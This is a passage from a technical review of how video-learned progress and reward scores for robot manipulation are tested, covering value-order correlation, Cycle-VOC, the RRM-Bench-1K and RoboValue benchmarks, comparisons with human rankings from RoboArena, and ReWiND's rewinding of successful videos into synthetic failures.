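This combination improved on the best alternative by 38% on seven Meta-World tasks and by 35% on three tasks with a simulated robot hand. Every method received the success reward, so the gains reflect the added guidance and aren't evidence that the entropy term can recognise success. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus alone in these tests, perhaps because its scores varied so much in scale that they outweighed the bonus.

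The team also scored videos of a real robot picking up a bowl, and the expert videos scored higher than random ones. But the two kinds of video differ in both the robot's motion and its effect, so this comparison does not show which difference affected the scores.

### Familiarity as a guide

The case for these rewards is that the area around successful behaviour is a sensible place for a robot to start searching. A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, like the one from Rank2Reward's classifier, also discourages a policy from exploiting errors in the score. Diffusion Reward removed its novelty bonus for a task in which a robot hand had to manipulate a pen, because a large bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen.

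Checking success corrects the empty-hand error only if the success reward is large enough. Suppose an unusual but successful route scores one standard deviation below the familiar motion on Diffusion Reward's entropy term for 100 steps. With $\alpha = 0.95$, this lowers its total reward by $100 \times 0.05 = 5$, ignoring discounting and the novelty bonus. A single success reward of 1 would not make up the difference, so the policy would earn more by repeating the familiar motion and failing.

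Familiarity can also depend on superficial details. Some imitation methods reward a robot when its video frames match those of a demonstration. Liu and colleagues found that such methods performed poorly when the robot and objects started in a wide range of positions. They argue that nearly identical starting positions let these methods rely on overall appearance.

For the success check, Zhang, Luo and colleagues had a human supervisor award a success bonus while ReWiND's policy practised. They could not simply set a threshold on their progress score, because its range varied between unfamiliar tasks.

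A vision-language model can replace the supervisor, but *VLAW* (2026) reports that such a model accepted too many failures as successes when it gave a plain yes or no. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced these errors on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold may also reject some successes, but the video-game experiments suggest that this does less harm than rewarding failures.

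## Testing whether a score follows elapsed time or the task state

A common test of a video-learned score is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely a model's scores for the frames of a video follow the order in which the frames occurred. It usually takes the form of Spearman's rank correlation. The calculation replaces each score with its rank, gives tied scores their average rank, and correlates the ranks $R_t$ with the frame numbers $t$:

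$$\text{VOC} = \frac{\sum_t (R_t - \bar R)(t - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (R_t - \bar R)^2 \; \sum_t (t - \bar t)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The VOC ranges from −1, for scores that fall throughout, to 1, for scores that rise throughout. In the dropped run of the cup task, true progress is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0. The three zeros share rank 2, so the ranks are 2, 4, 5, 2 and 2, and the VOC is $-2/\sqrt{8 \times 10}$, or about −0.22.

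| Score | Successful run | Dropped run | Stalled run | Reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True progress | 1 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −1 |

On the successful run, a score that only tracks elapsed time and a perfect measure of progress both get a VOC of 1. Their VOCs differ on the failed runs, but there a higher VOC no longer means a better model, because a model that scores the dropped run correctly gets −0.22. On the stalled run, even a perfect measure of progress gets 0.71, since one early rise followed by ties still counts as a rising trend.

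### What VOC was designed for

Ma and colleagues introduced VOC together with GVL, their method for scoring shuffled frames with a vision-language model. They wanted to check GVL's scores on 50 robot datasets, but training policies on all those tasks and robots would have been too expensive. Earlier researchers had plotted scores for a few demonstrations and judged by eye whether the curve rose smoothly. VOC expressed that judgment as a number, so the team could use it on 1,000 videos.

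VOC depends on both the model and the video. A low VOC suggests a poor model if the video shows an expert making steady progress. If the model is reliable, it suggests a poor video, perhaps because the robot repeats itself or the camera misses the action.

Ma and colleagues used GVL this way to compare datasets. RT-1, which human operators recorded with a fairly fixed camera, averaged 0.74, and the similar Bridge dataset averaged 0.51. DROID, a large collection of household tasks, averaged −0.01. In many of its low-scoring recordings, the camera angle was poor or something blocked the view of the arm or the objects. Other researchers had already found that a policy improved when they left DROID out of its training data, which supports the low rating.

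RoboNet, a dataset that robots collected by themselves, averaged −0.85, which means that the model put the frames in nearly the reverse order. Ma and colleagues attribute such low scores to aimless movement that has no smooth order to recover. That doesn't explain the reversal, because a model that could not order the frames would average around 0.

VOC also worked as a filter for individual attempts. GVL counted a simulated attempt as a success if its correlation reached 0.5. The correlations of failed attempts were spread roughly evenly, and an even spread from −1 to 1 would put a quarter of them above that threshold. Even so, at every threshold the researchers tried, policies that imitated only the attempts above it did better than a policy that imitated all of them. When the researchers instead asked the vision-language model directly which attempts had succeeded, only a third of the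 attempts it labeled successful had succeeded, and training on them often made the policy worse.

There is also some evidence that VOC predicts whether scores will help a policy. GVL's scores made the policy worse on two of the seven real-world two-armed tasks. Those two tasks had average VOCs of 0.09 and 0.19, while the other five had averages of at least 0.43.

### OpenGVL

*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a public benchmark for vision-language models. A model scores 15 shuffled frames from each of 50 recordings in four datasets. The researchers also keep two electronics assembly datasets private so that developers can't train on them. The best open models of the time had a VOC about 60–70% as high as that of the best proprietary models.

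Differences between models make it harder to judge data by VOC. On the same recordings of a Franka robot arm, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 and the open model Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.02, so someone who saw only Gemma's score might have concluded that the recordings were poor.

Budzianowski and colleagues also looked for faults in datasets that hobbyists and researchers had shared online. In one low-scoring dataset, a toy excavator was supposed to dig grass and dump it in a truck, but the instructions didn't specify how much grass was enough. In another dataset, the instruction was to move a vial to "another pocket", though there were several. VOC is useful for this kind of screening because a person can check whatever it flags. However, a dataset's average VOC can be high even when one recording is bad. In one such dataset, the team found the one faulty recording among 150 by comparing the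 individual curves.

They call a high VOC a necessary but not sufficient sign of quality. For some tasks, though, it isn't necessary. Ma and colleagues caution that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a unique order, unlike wiping and stirring.

### What a high VOC establishes

A high VOC on successful videos supports the claim that a model gives later frames higher scores. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) reports VOC only for clean successful demonstrations. It has separate tests for whether the last score predicts the outcome and whether the score drops and rebounds when the robot has to retry.

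A stricter version plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, call the result Cycle-VOC. It averages the score's correlation with rising progress in the forward half and its correlation with falling progress in the backward half. A score that tracks only elapsed time gets 1 in the forward half and −1 in the backward half, so its average is 0.

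RoboReward-4B and Robometer-4B had similar VOCs in this benchmark, 0.83 and 0.86, but their Cycle-VOCs were 0.44 and 0.89. TOPReward-32B, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete, had the largest drop, from 0.94 to 0.25. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol scored high on both, at 0.99 and 0.96. A high Cycle-VOC is good evidence that a score doesn't just track elapsed time but, like the reversed cup run, it can't show whether the score follows the arm or the object.

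### A benchmark of real failures

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, which accompanies their survey, to separate the task from its usual cues. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots in response to camera images, so the failures arose naturally. The videos cover three types of single-arm robot and two types of dual-arm robot.

Many of the videos repeat an attempt, either from another camera or with a narrower instruction. The proportions in the paper imply fewer than 220 separate attempts. The researchers also chose attempts that would make useful contrasts, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often robots fail in each way.

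For every task, the annotators listed the conditions that earn credit. They then went through each execution frame by frame and marked when the robot completed something, failed an attempt or lost an earlier achievement. A program converted these events into a score over time. It withdrew credit if an object that had to stay in place moved, but when the instruction only required an action, the credit remained after the robot moved on.

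In one execution, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. It shelves a book, then knocks over the whole shelf at 19.6 seconds, and the task-state label drops to 0. Liang and colleagues also computed a label that adds up completed actions, which here ends at 0.25. The two labels end at different values in more than a third of the executions.

Four groups of videos, which the researchers call contrast suites, each separate the task from something that usually accompanies it.

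| Suite | What it compares | Example of the difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | A motion that has its intended effect and one that doesn't | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A correct manipulation and one with the wrong object, place or order | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | An achievement that lasts and one that is lost | The robot knocks over the shelf it has been filling |
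| Visibility | The same execution from a clear view and a poor one | The wrist camera faces the front of a drawer and misses what goes inside |

### Two controls that ignore the video

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are versions of models built to score robots, seven are general-purpose vision-language models, and one assigns probabilities to fixed answers.

The main test checks whether an evaluator's score moves in the right direction. The researchers adapted it from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot policies from their progress curves. They compared moments one second apart and kept the 17,381 steps where the task-state label changed. The label fell in 1,702 of them, or 9.8%.

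For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that are real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicts. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. An unchanged score counts as a miss in either direction.

A control that always predicts "rising" is right 90.2% of the time, because that share of the steps rise. Its F1 is about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, which gives a Macro-F1 of 0.474, higher than 9 of the 18 specialised models tested with a single camera. The results for falls are therefore much more informative than overall accuracy.

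The other control outputs elapsed time as a fraction of the video. Its VOC is 1.000, higher than that of any evaluator, and its F1 on falls is 0. It gives every video the same final score, so it cannot rank attempts and gets 0 on Kendall's $\tau$, which Liang and colleagues use to compare the order of the final scores with the order of actual completion within each task.

### Results for individual models

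The table compares elapsed time with four of the evaluators. The two general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each appear twice because the researchers queried them in two ways. In a sequence query, the model receives all the frames in order and gives a completion percentage for each. In a pair query, it receives two frames one second apart and indicates only whether progress rose or fell, so there is no VOC or final score.

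| Evaluator | VOC | Final ranking ($\tau$) | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair | – | – | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 |
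| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | – | – | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |

The VOCs in this table are Pearson correlations, which also depend on how evenly the scores rise, so they are not directly comparable with those from GVL. For example, the scores 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1 have a Spearman correlation of 1 with time but a Pearson correlation of 0.72.

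RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest F1 on falls, but this doesn't mean that it tracks elapsed time. It learned to grade whole attempts from 1 to 5, and its grade stayed the same on 73% of the steps. A scale this coarse can follow the general upward trend of a successful attempt and still miss most individual changes. Robometer, which learned partly from comparisons between executions, changes its score more often, but over four-fifths of the falls it predicts are false alarms.

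VOC gives some indication of how well models handle falls. Its rank correlation with F1 on falls is 0.71 across the seven general-purpose models, but only 0.38 across the 18 specialised ones. In about a third of pairs of specialised models, the one with the higher VOC has the lower F1 on falls.

The low scores on falls also partly reflect how strict the test is. About half of the falls (863) come at the end of a failed attempt. The labelling program grants temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. An evaluator that never gave this credit has none to withdraw, but the test still counts its unchanged score as a miss. RRM-Bench-1K also scores every step without smoothing, whereas the version in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* smooths the scores and leaves out steps near the boundaries of an interval, so brief fluctuations lower the results more in RRM-Bench-1K.

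### Which setbacks the models recognise

Another 704 falls follow a dropped object or a failed release. Liang and colleagues tested whether evaluators recognise these falls by comparing each evaluator's recall on them with how often it predicts a fall overall. The two rates would be the same for an evaluator that guessed at random. For every general-purpose model, recall was at least 10 percentage points higher than the overall rate.

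They did much worse on the 54 falls that follow a placement in the wrong location, and none exceeded its general rate by more than 4 points. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Robometer was among the better models on these falls, at 19 points above its general rate, but no specialised model recognised more than half of them. A dropped object looks wrong in almost any task, but a model can detect a wrong placement only by comparing the basket with the instruction.

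The 66 falls that follow the loss of an earlier achievement come closest to testing whether a score can go down when progress is lost. Robometer detected 55% of them, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine, which compares pairs of images, detected 68%. RoboReward detected none. These falls come from only seven executions, so the exact percentages mean little. When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, the scores from five of the nine plotted evaluators dropped to 0.05 or below, while two ended higher than before.

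### When time and the task diverge

In 131 executions, the task-state label falls at some point or ends short of completion. For each one, Liang and colleagues calculated whether an evaluator's scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time or with the label. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time in most of these executions.

Robometer's scores were closer to elapsed time in 75% of these executions, RoboReward's in about 70%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%. This is the benchmark's most direct evidence that many scores track elapsed time, or something that increases with it, more closely than they track the task state.

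However, the median gap between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every evaluator. An attempt that stops halfway can still make steady progress until then, so elapsed time and task progress often remain closely correlated even in these executions. A stronger correlation with time also doesn't show how the model computed its score, since an arm that keeps moving forward would produce the same pattern.

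Liang and colleagues also tested whether evaluators' scores change with how much of a task the instruction covers. They compared scores under a narrow instruction, such as moving one object, and the full instruction at moments when the robot had fulfilled only the narrow one. With sequence queries, the general-purpose models scored the robot higher under the narrow instruction in 68–90% of cases. The four versions of Robo-Dopamine did so in only 29–38%, which suggests that their scores depend little on the instruction's wording.

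### Final scores can rank whole executions

The final scores gave much better results. In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others, and the researchers checked whether the most complete attempt also had the highest final score. It did in 85% of these tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and in 75% with Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters. Choosing an attempt at random would be right 44% of the time. A score based only on elapsed time would do no better than random, so these models must be using information about the outcome from the images.

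The scores also worked for filtering data. Overall, 47% of the attempts were fully complete. Among the tenth with each model's highest final scores, the share was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone could therefore use RoboReward to select good demonstrations for a policy to imitate, even though it almost never detects a setback as it happens.

The failed attempts in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites are a good test of whether the models simply recognise familiar movements that usually lead to success, because the robot's movement in these attempts often looks right. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these 34 failures got a final score at least as high as the median complete attempt at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models therefore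 gave most of these failures a final score below that median, including failures that had received partial credit earlier in the attempt.

Not every model can do this. TOPReward picked the most complete attempt in 38% of tasks, worse than chance, and gave 56% of the 34 failures scores typical of success. VLAC-Cut had the best F1 on falls among the specialised models with a single camera, but it gave success-like scores to half of the same failures. A team might reasonably choose one model to filter recordings and another to monitor a robot.

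### Pair and sequence queries

Switching from pair to sequence queries lowered recall on falls for all seven general-purpose models and raised precision. For GPT-6.1 Sol, recall went from 0.355 to 0.244 and precision from 0.326 to 0.736. With sequence queries, the models predicted a fall on only 1.9–3.9% of steps, so they missed most falls. More than half of the predicted falls were correct for every model except GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

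A model that sees the whole video can identify a brief backward movement as part of a larger advance, whereas a pair of frames lacks that context and makes every small change stand out. Liang and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results, but the two formats also allow different answers. A pair query requires a choice between rising and falling, while a sequence query lets the model give two frames the same percentage.

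That difference affects which format looks better overall. GPT-6.1 Sol had a Macro-F1 of 0.632 with pairs but 0.553 with sequences, largely because its percentages often stayed the same while the task advanced. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the same percentage on fewer steps and did slightly better with sequences (0.624) than with pairs (0.603).

The sequence format also raises the concern about chronological order that led Ma and colleagues to shuffle frames. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with frames in order than with GVL's shuffled frames, with a VOC of 0.891 versus 0.788, a final-ranking $\tau$ of 0.601 versus 0.271, and an F1 on falls of 0.305 versus 0.240. The prompts also differed, and the one for ordered frames included an instruction not to force percentages upwards. Still, this newer model did not need shuffled frames to detect setbacks.

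Both formats had trouble when the camera missed the important part of the scene. A poor view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators, and none could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. More cameras helped some evaluators. In executions with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls with pair queries rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received all three views.

In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still answered "rising" on 55–99% of the steps, although the format gave them no way to decline. With sequence queries, the general-purpose models kept their percentages almost constant. That was sensible given what they could see, but the direction test counted it as an error because the task was advancing out of view.

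## How reward models score failed, reversed and repeated executions

RRM-Bench-1K compares scores with labels of the task state. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tests three reward models against human judgment on real robot attempts. The RoboValue benchmark uses executions that people recorded to provoke particular errors.

### Agreement with human rankings

The attempts came from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a project in which evaluators at seven universities ran robot policies on tasks they chose. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running, and they scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

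Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on 723 of these tasks, each with two to six attempts. They retrained ReWiND on a large collection of robot demonstrations. For GVL, they used GPT-5 to score the shuffled frames. They gave Robo-Dopamine a goal image from a successful attempt and left that attempt out of the test.

A model ordered a pair of attempts at the same task correctly if it ranked the one with the higher human score above the other. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to the low-to-mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to 52–62% for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard. The tool-use category had only 47 tasks, so small differences between models there mean little.

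To rank the attempts, the researchers added up a model's scores over all the steps:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \hat{r}_t$$

This rule can favour long attempts. RoboArena's evaluators stopped an attempt when the robot completed the task or reached a time limit, so a success could be much shorter than a failure. Suppose a perfect measure of progress scores the cup task. The successful run ends after five frames with a total of 2.5. A robot that grasps the cup and then stalls until a limit of 20 frames collects 0.25 in each of 19 frames, or 4.75, so the stalled run ranks higher.

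Scoring the same number of frames from every attempt would only partly solve the problem. A robot that has the cup above the shelf by the second of five frames but never puts it down still gets a total score of 3. Ranking by the final score, as in RRM-Bench-1K, avoids both errors. The ranking rule may therefore explain some of the disagreement with people. But the same rule applied to every category, so it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy was lower on the harder tasks.

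The human scores have limitations too. Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to score the greatest progress the robot achieved, so an attempt that put the cup on the shelf and then knocked it off could keep a high score. If a model correctly lowered its score after the fall, its score might differ from the evaluator's. Evaluators also regularly preferred one of two attempts they had scored equally, for instance because the robot moved faster. The accuracy figures leave out these preferences because they count only pairs with different scores.

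### The lid and the nuts

Tian and colleagues filmed one of their main examples on their own robot, which was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In another video, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. Nuts spilled outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

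Neither example is good evidence that the models track elapsed time. The collision broke a condition in the instruction, but the lid still moved closer to the table, so a score based only on the lid's position should have risen. In the pouring video, the scores could have depended on the cup's movement and not on where the nuts landed. Because GVL scored shuffled frames, its rising scores must have come from something visible, such as the tilt of the cup.

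### Adding failures to the prompt

The researchers then gave GVL examples of failures to see whether its rankings would move closer to people's. They first used a language model to summarise the evaluators' comments on each task as a list of common mistakes, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it. Giving GVL these lists alone made little or no difference.

Adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and pushing tasks, where mistakes tend to be obvious. The images were not enough on the hardest tasks, but when the examples also included a score for every step, GVL improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video where the robot dropped a wiper, GVL's score fell sharply at the drop only when it was given these scored examples.

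The failures had no step-by-step labels, so the researchers had to produce the scores. They asked GVL to score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This selection relies on totals, so it could carry over the same bias towards long attempts. The failures also came from the tasks in the test, so the gains are evidence that closely matched examples help, not that a general warning about failure would.

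### Staged errors and recoveries

RoboValue, from Liu and colleagues, has 2,792 test executions of 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. People controlled the robots with handheld controllers, and in the failed executions they deliberately made a specified mistake. These mistakes are less natural than a policy's own failures, but they allow close comparisons between runs that start with the same mistake.

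In one of the benchmark's tasks, a robot is setting out a tea set when the lid slips from its gripper on the way to the teapot. In the error continuation version, the robot leaves the lid where it fell. In the effective recovery version, it picks up the lid and puts it on the teapot. In the ineffective recovery version, it tries again and drops the lid a second time. In all three versions, the robot then moves on to the canister and the tongs.

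The recovery test divides each run into stages and checks the direction of the score in each one:

| Run | Initial error | Error left alone | Attempted correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error continuation | fall | no rise | – | – |
| Effective recovery | fall | – | rise | rise |
| Ineffective recovery | fall | – | rise | fall |

To measure the direction, the researchers compare every earlier score in a stage with every later one:

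$$D = \frac{\sum_{i<j} d_i d_j\, \Delta_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} d_i d_j\, |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = s_j - s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score at sample $i$, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in score from sample $i$ to sample $j$, and $d_i$ is the duration that sample $i$ represents. $D$ is 1 if the score only rises during the stage and −1 if it only falls. A run passes only if every stage has the right direction. If scores went up or down at random, about a quarter of the error continuations and an eighth of each kind of recovery would pass, or one run in six on average.

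A second test checks whether a model's score shows when the robot's error began. It measures the gap between the start of the score's largest decline and the moment people marked as the start of the error. The gap is given as a percentage of the run's length, so lower is better. Memory-VOC is the ordinary VOC on successful runs in which the robot repeats an action or returns to a scene that looks the same.

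| Score | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Error in locating the mistake | Recovery test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 72.4% | 0% |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 37.0% | 16.0% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 29.8% | 24.8% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 25.5% | 26.5% |
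| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 29.7% | 32.5% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B Preview | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 28.4% | 38.8% |

Robo-Dopamine received one demonstration of each task, while the other models received none. It had the highest pass rate on the recovery test, but failed more than 60% of runs. TOPReward followed the order of successful runs almost perfectly, but did no better than random numbers on recovery.

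Locating the mistake was also difficult. Flora-Rewarder, the most accurate model in the benchmark, would be off by about 15 seconds on average in a one-minute run. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 12 did worse than random numbers. One reason is that the largest drop in score may have nothing to do with the mistake. In one run, the score from RoboFAC, a model trained to answer questions about robot failures, fell near the mistake but had already fallen by more while the robot was working normally.

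GPT-6.1 Sol's results show that a model can judge outcomes well but miss setbacks. In 90% of comparisons between a successful run and a failed one, it gave the successful run a higher final score. But its score fell during the initial error in only 54–66% of runs, depending on the version. The score rose after 89% of effective recoveries but fell after only 48% of ineffective ones.

TOPReward had a larger gap, with its score rising after 79% of effective recoveries and falling after 28% of ineffective ones. A score that tracked elapsed time would have an even larger gap because it would rise after every recovery, effective or not. But a gap could also appear if the score rose whenever the robot became active again, whether or not it had fixed the mistake. In one ineffective recovery, Robo-Dopamine's score dipped after the second failure and then rose again while the error remained.

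Like RRM-Bench-1K, the recovery test can penalise a reasonable score. If a model gives no credit until the lid is on the teapot, its score stays level when the lid slips, and the model fails that run. RoboReward's five-level scale probably explains much of its low pass rate of 3.1%. RoboFAC passed 33.8% of runs, the most of any model without a demonstration, although its VOC was only 0.20. A score that often falls will catch more setbacks, but it will also sometimes fall when nothing has gone wrong.

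### What each kind of execution can diagnose

These tests expose different errors, and most of the wrong results have more than one possible cause.

| Execution | Wrong result | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Score keeps rising | The model counts time | Few, because the scene does not change |
| Reversed | Score does not fall | The score depends on the order of the input | An expectation that events run forwards, or a coarse scale |
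| Failed, with the usual motion | Score rises as in a success | The score follows the arm | Counting time, or missing a visual detail |
| Repeated action | Score returns to an earlier level | The model does not keep track of completed work | Too few frames to show the repetition |
| Unsafe act on the way to the goal | Score does not fall | The model ignores a condition in the instruction | The score covers progress only |

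**Stalled runs.** A stall reveals when a score is tracking elapsed time, as in the cup task and Zhang and An's pauses. RoboValue has no stalled runs, but Liu and colleagues mention another benchmark, Suboptimal-Value-Bench, which checks whether scores stay constant while a robot hesitates. Liang and colleagues found that Robometer's score levelled off or fluctuated without approaching success in examples where robots stalled, moved back and forth or stopped early. These examples were selected, but their scores do not appear to track elapsed time. If a model predicts the chance of success, its score can correctly fall during a stall, because a robot that has been stuck for a minute may be less likely to finish.

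**Reversed runs.** Reversing a video keeps every image and changes only the order. A reversed placement looks much like an ordinary removal, but in a reversed pour the nuts fly up from the plate into the cup. A model may do badly on a video like the reversed pour because it has never seen such events.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tested general video models on reversed clips and separately changed the position codes, which mark each frame's place in the sequence. When the codes agreed with the order of the frames, most models could follow reversed clips, although these were harder. Their mistakes often matched the usual direction of events. For example, when a construction video played backwards, so that it looked like a demolition, the models' answers described the building as going up. A reward model with the same tendency could raise its score during a reversed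 video even if it did not count frames.

Cycle-VOC averages the results for the forward and backward halves, so the backward result can be calculated from the two published figures. For TOPReward it is about −0.43, so the score tended to rise while the robot's work was being undone. For RoboReward it is about 0.06, closer to what a level score would give. Only TOPReward's result resembles elapsed time, and it may have another explanation, because the model scores whether the video so far shows a completed task, and by the backward half the video includes one. TOPReward's Cycle-VOC was higher, at 0.54, when the benchmark used different robots.

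Newer general-purpose models seem to handle reversal much better. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) scored models separately on forward and reversed videos. On one set of robot recordings, GPT-5.2 got 0.90 forwards and 0.16 backwards, while Gemini 3 Pro got 0.81 and 0.59. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures in RoboValue, which used different recordings and prompts, imply about 0.94 for the backward half, so the comparison is only rough. The RoboBrain 2.5 model got 0.83 forwards and 0.89 backwards, but its training included data from most of the collections in the test.

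**Repeated actions.** When a robot puts four pens in a holder, its arm returns to nearly the same position after each one, so a model has to keep track of the earlier pens or detect them in the holder. Memory-VOC was close to 0 for Robometer and −0.24 for the 4-billion-parameter version of RynnValue. Both models receive eight frames spread over the run so far, but they do not seem to use this partial history well. The prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol included instructions to keep credit for completed work and to lower the score if that work was undone.

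A low score on repeated actions is evidence against time-tracking, since a model that tracked only elapsed time would score a perfect 1. A high score is ambiguous unless the model also passes the reversal test. Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both tests, which suggests that they use the history. TOPReward did well only on repeated actions, as a time-tracking model would.

The order of the steps can affect scores too. When people set out the tea set in a different order, Robo-Dopamine gave much more credit for placing the cup last than for placing it first. A difference this large suggests that a step's position in the run influences its score, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that identical steps may be worth different amounts at different points in a task.

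**Natural mistakes.** A failed attempt that looks like a success can show that a score follows the arm's movement, but only if the model could see the failure. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which uses a video-language model as a robot's only reward, describes three recurring errors in its own and other models: missing brief events, misjudging partly hidden objects, and giving moderate scores when an object is close to its goal but not in place. A model could make any of these errors without tracking elapsed time. Tian and colleagues argue that limited information can't explain the overly high scores in their study, because people judged the attempts without touch or force sensors. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves, so they could see parts of the scene that the cameras missed.

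*Beyond Monotonic Progress* tested models on mistakes that human operators made and then corrected, such as an imprecise grasp. It compared each model's score just before a mistake with its score around when the operator began to correct it. The score fell in only 8.6% of comparisons for Robometer and 32.9% for TOPReward. Yet Robometer had a VOC of 0.99 on clean successful runs and distinguished successes from failures well.

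Robometer's result on this comparison is more likely to come from responding to how close the scene looks to success than from tracking time. The result looks like strong evidence of time-tracking because a clock would get 0%, but Robometer lowered its score when a video ran backwards and did not raise it steadily when a robot repeated an action. By the time an operator notices that the gripper has missed a spoon, the gripper is usually right beside it, so the image looks more like a successful grasp than the one from a few seconds earlier.

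## Synthetic failures made from successful videos

Videos of failed attempts are scarce and expensive to label, so several teams edit successful videos to look like failures. They play part of a video backwards, change its speed, cut it short or pair it with the wrong instruction. The edit provides most of the information needed for a label, and nobody has to record a robot failing.

### Rewinding

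ReWiND's reward model takes an instruction $z$ and every frame up to the present, $o_{1:t}$, and outputs a score $R$ between 0 and 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues start with ordinary time labels and add videos that don't match the instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t}, z) - t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

The first sum trains the model to output the fraction of the video that has elapsed. In the second sum, $o^{\text{other}}$ is an unrelated video, and the target for each of its frames is 0. A model that ignored the instruction could not fit both sets of targets.

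The next step is to rewind some of the videos. The procedure picks a random frame $i$, plays the video up to it, then appends the $k$ preceding frames in reverse order. The labels fall as the frames go back, so the $t$-th appended frame gets the label $(i-t)/T$. For a video of ten frames with $i = 6$ and $k = 4$, the result is:

| Position in edited video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
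|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The procedure discards frames 7 to 10 of the original. If the robot grasped a cup around frame 5, the edited video seems to show it grasping the cup and then letting go. Both videos have ten frames, but the tenth label is 1 in the original and 0.2 in the edited video, so a model that only counts frames can't fit both labels.

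However, each image keeps its original label when the video is rewound. Frame 4 is labeled 0.4 both forward and in reverse. Rewinding therefore helps only a model that uses the sequence, because a model that scored each image separately would learn nothing new.

During training, each video has an 80% chance of being rewound. In a tenth of the rewound videos, only the last three frames go backwards, to imitate attempts that come close to success. Each video also has a 20% chance of getting a mismatched instruction.

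As a last safeguard, Zhang and colleagues give a position code only to the first frame. If every frame had one, the model could base its score on the frame number. Marking the first frame still helps the model distinguish pushing from pulling. This restriction makes it harder for the model to count frames but may not prevent it, because each score depends on all the frames so far and their number keeps growing.

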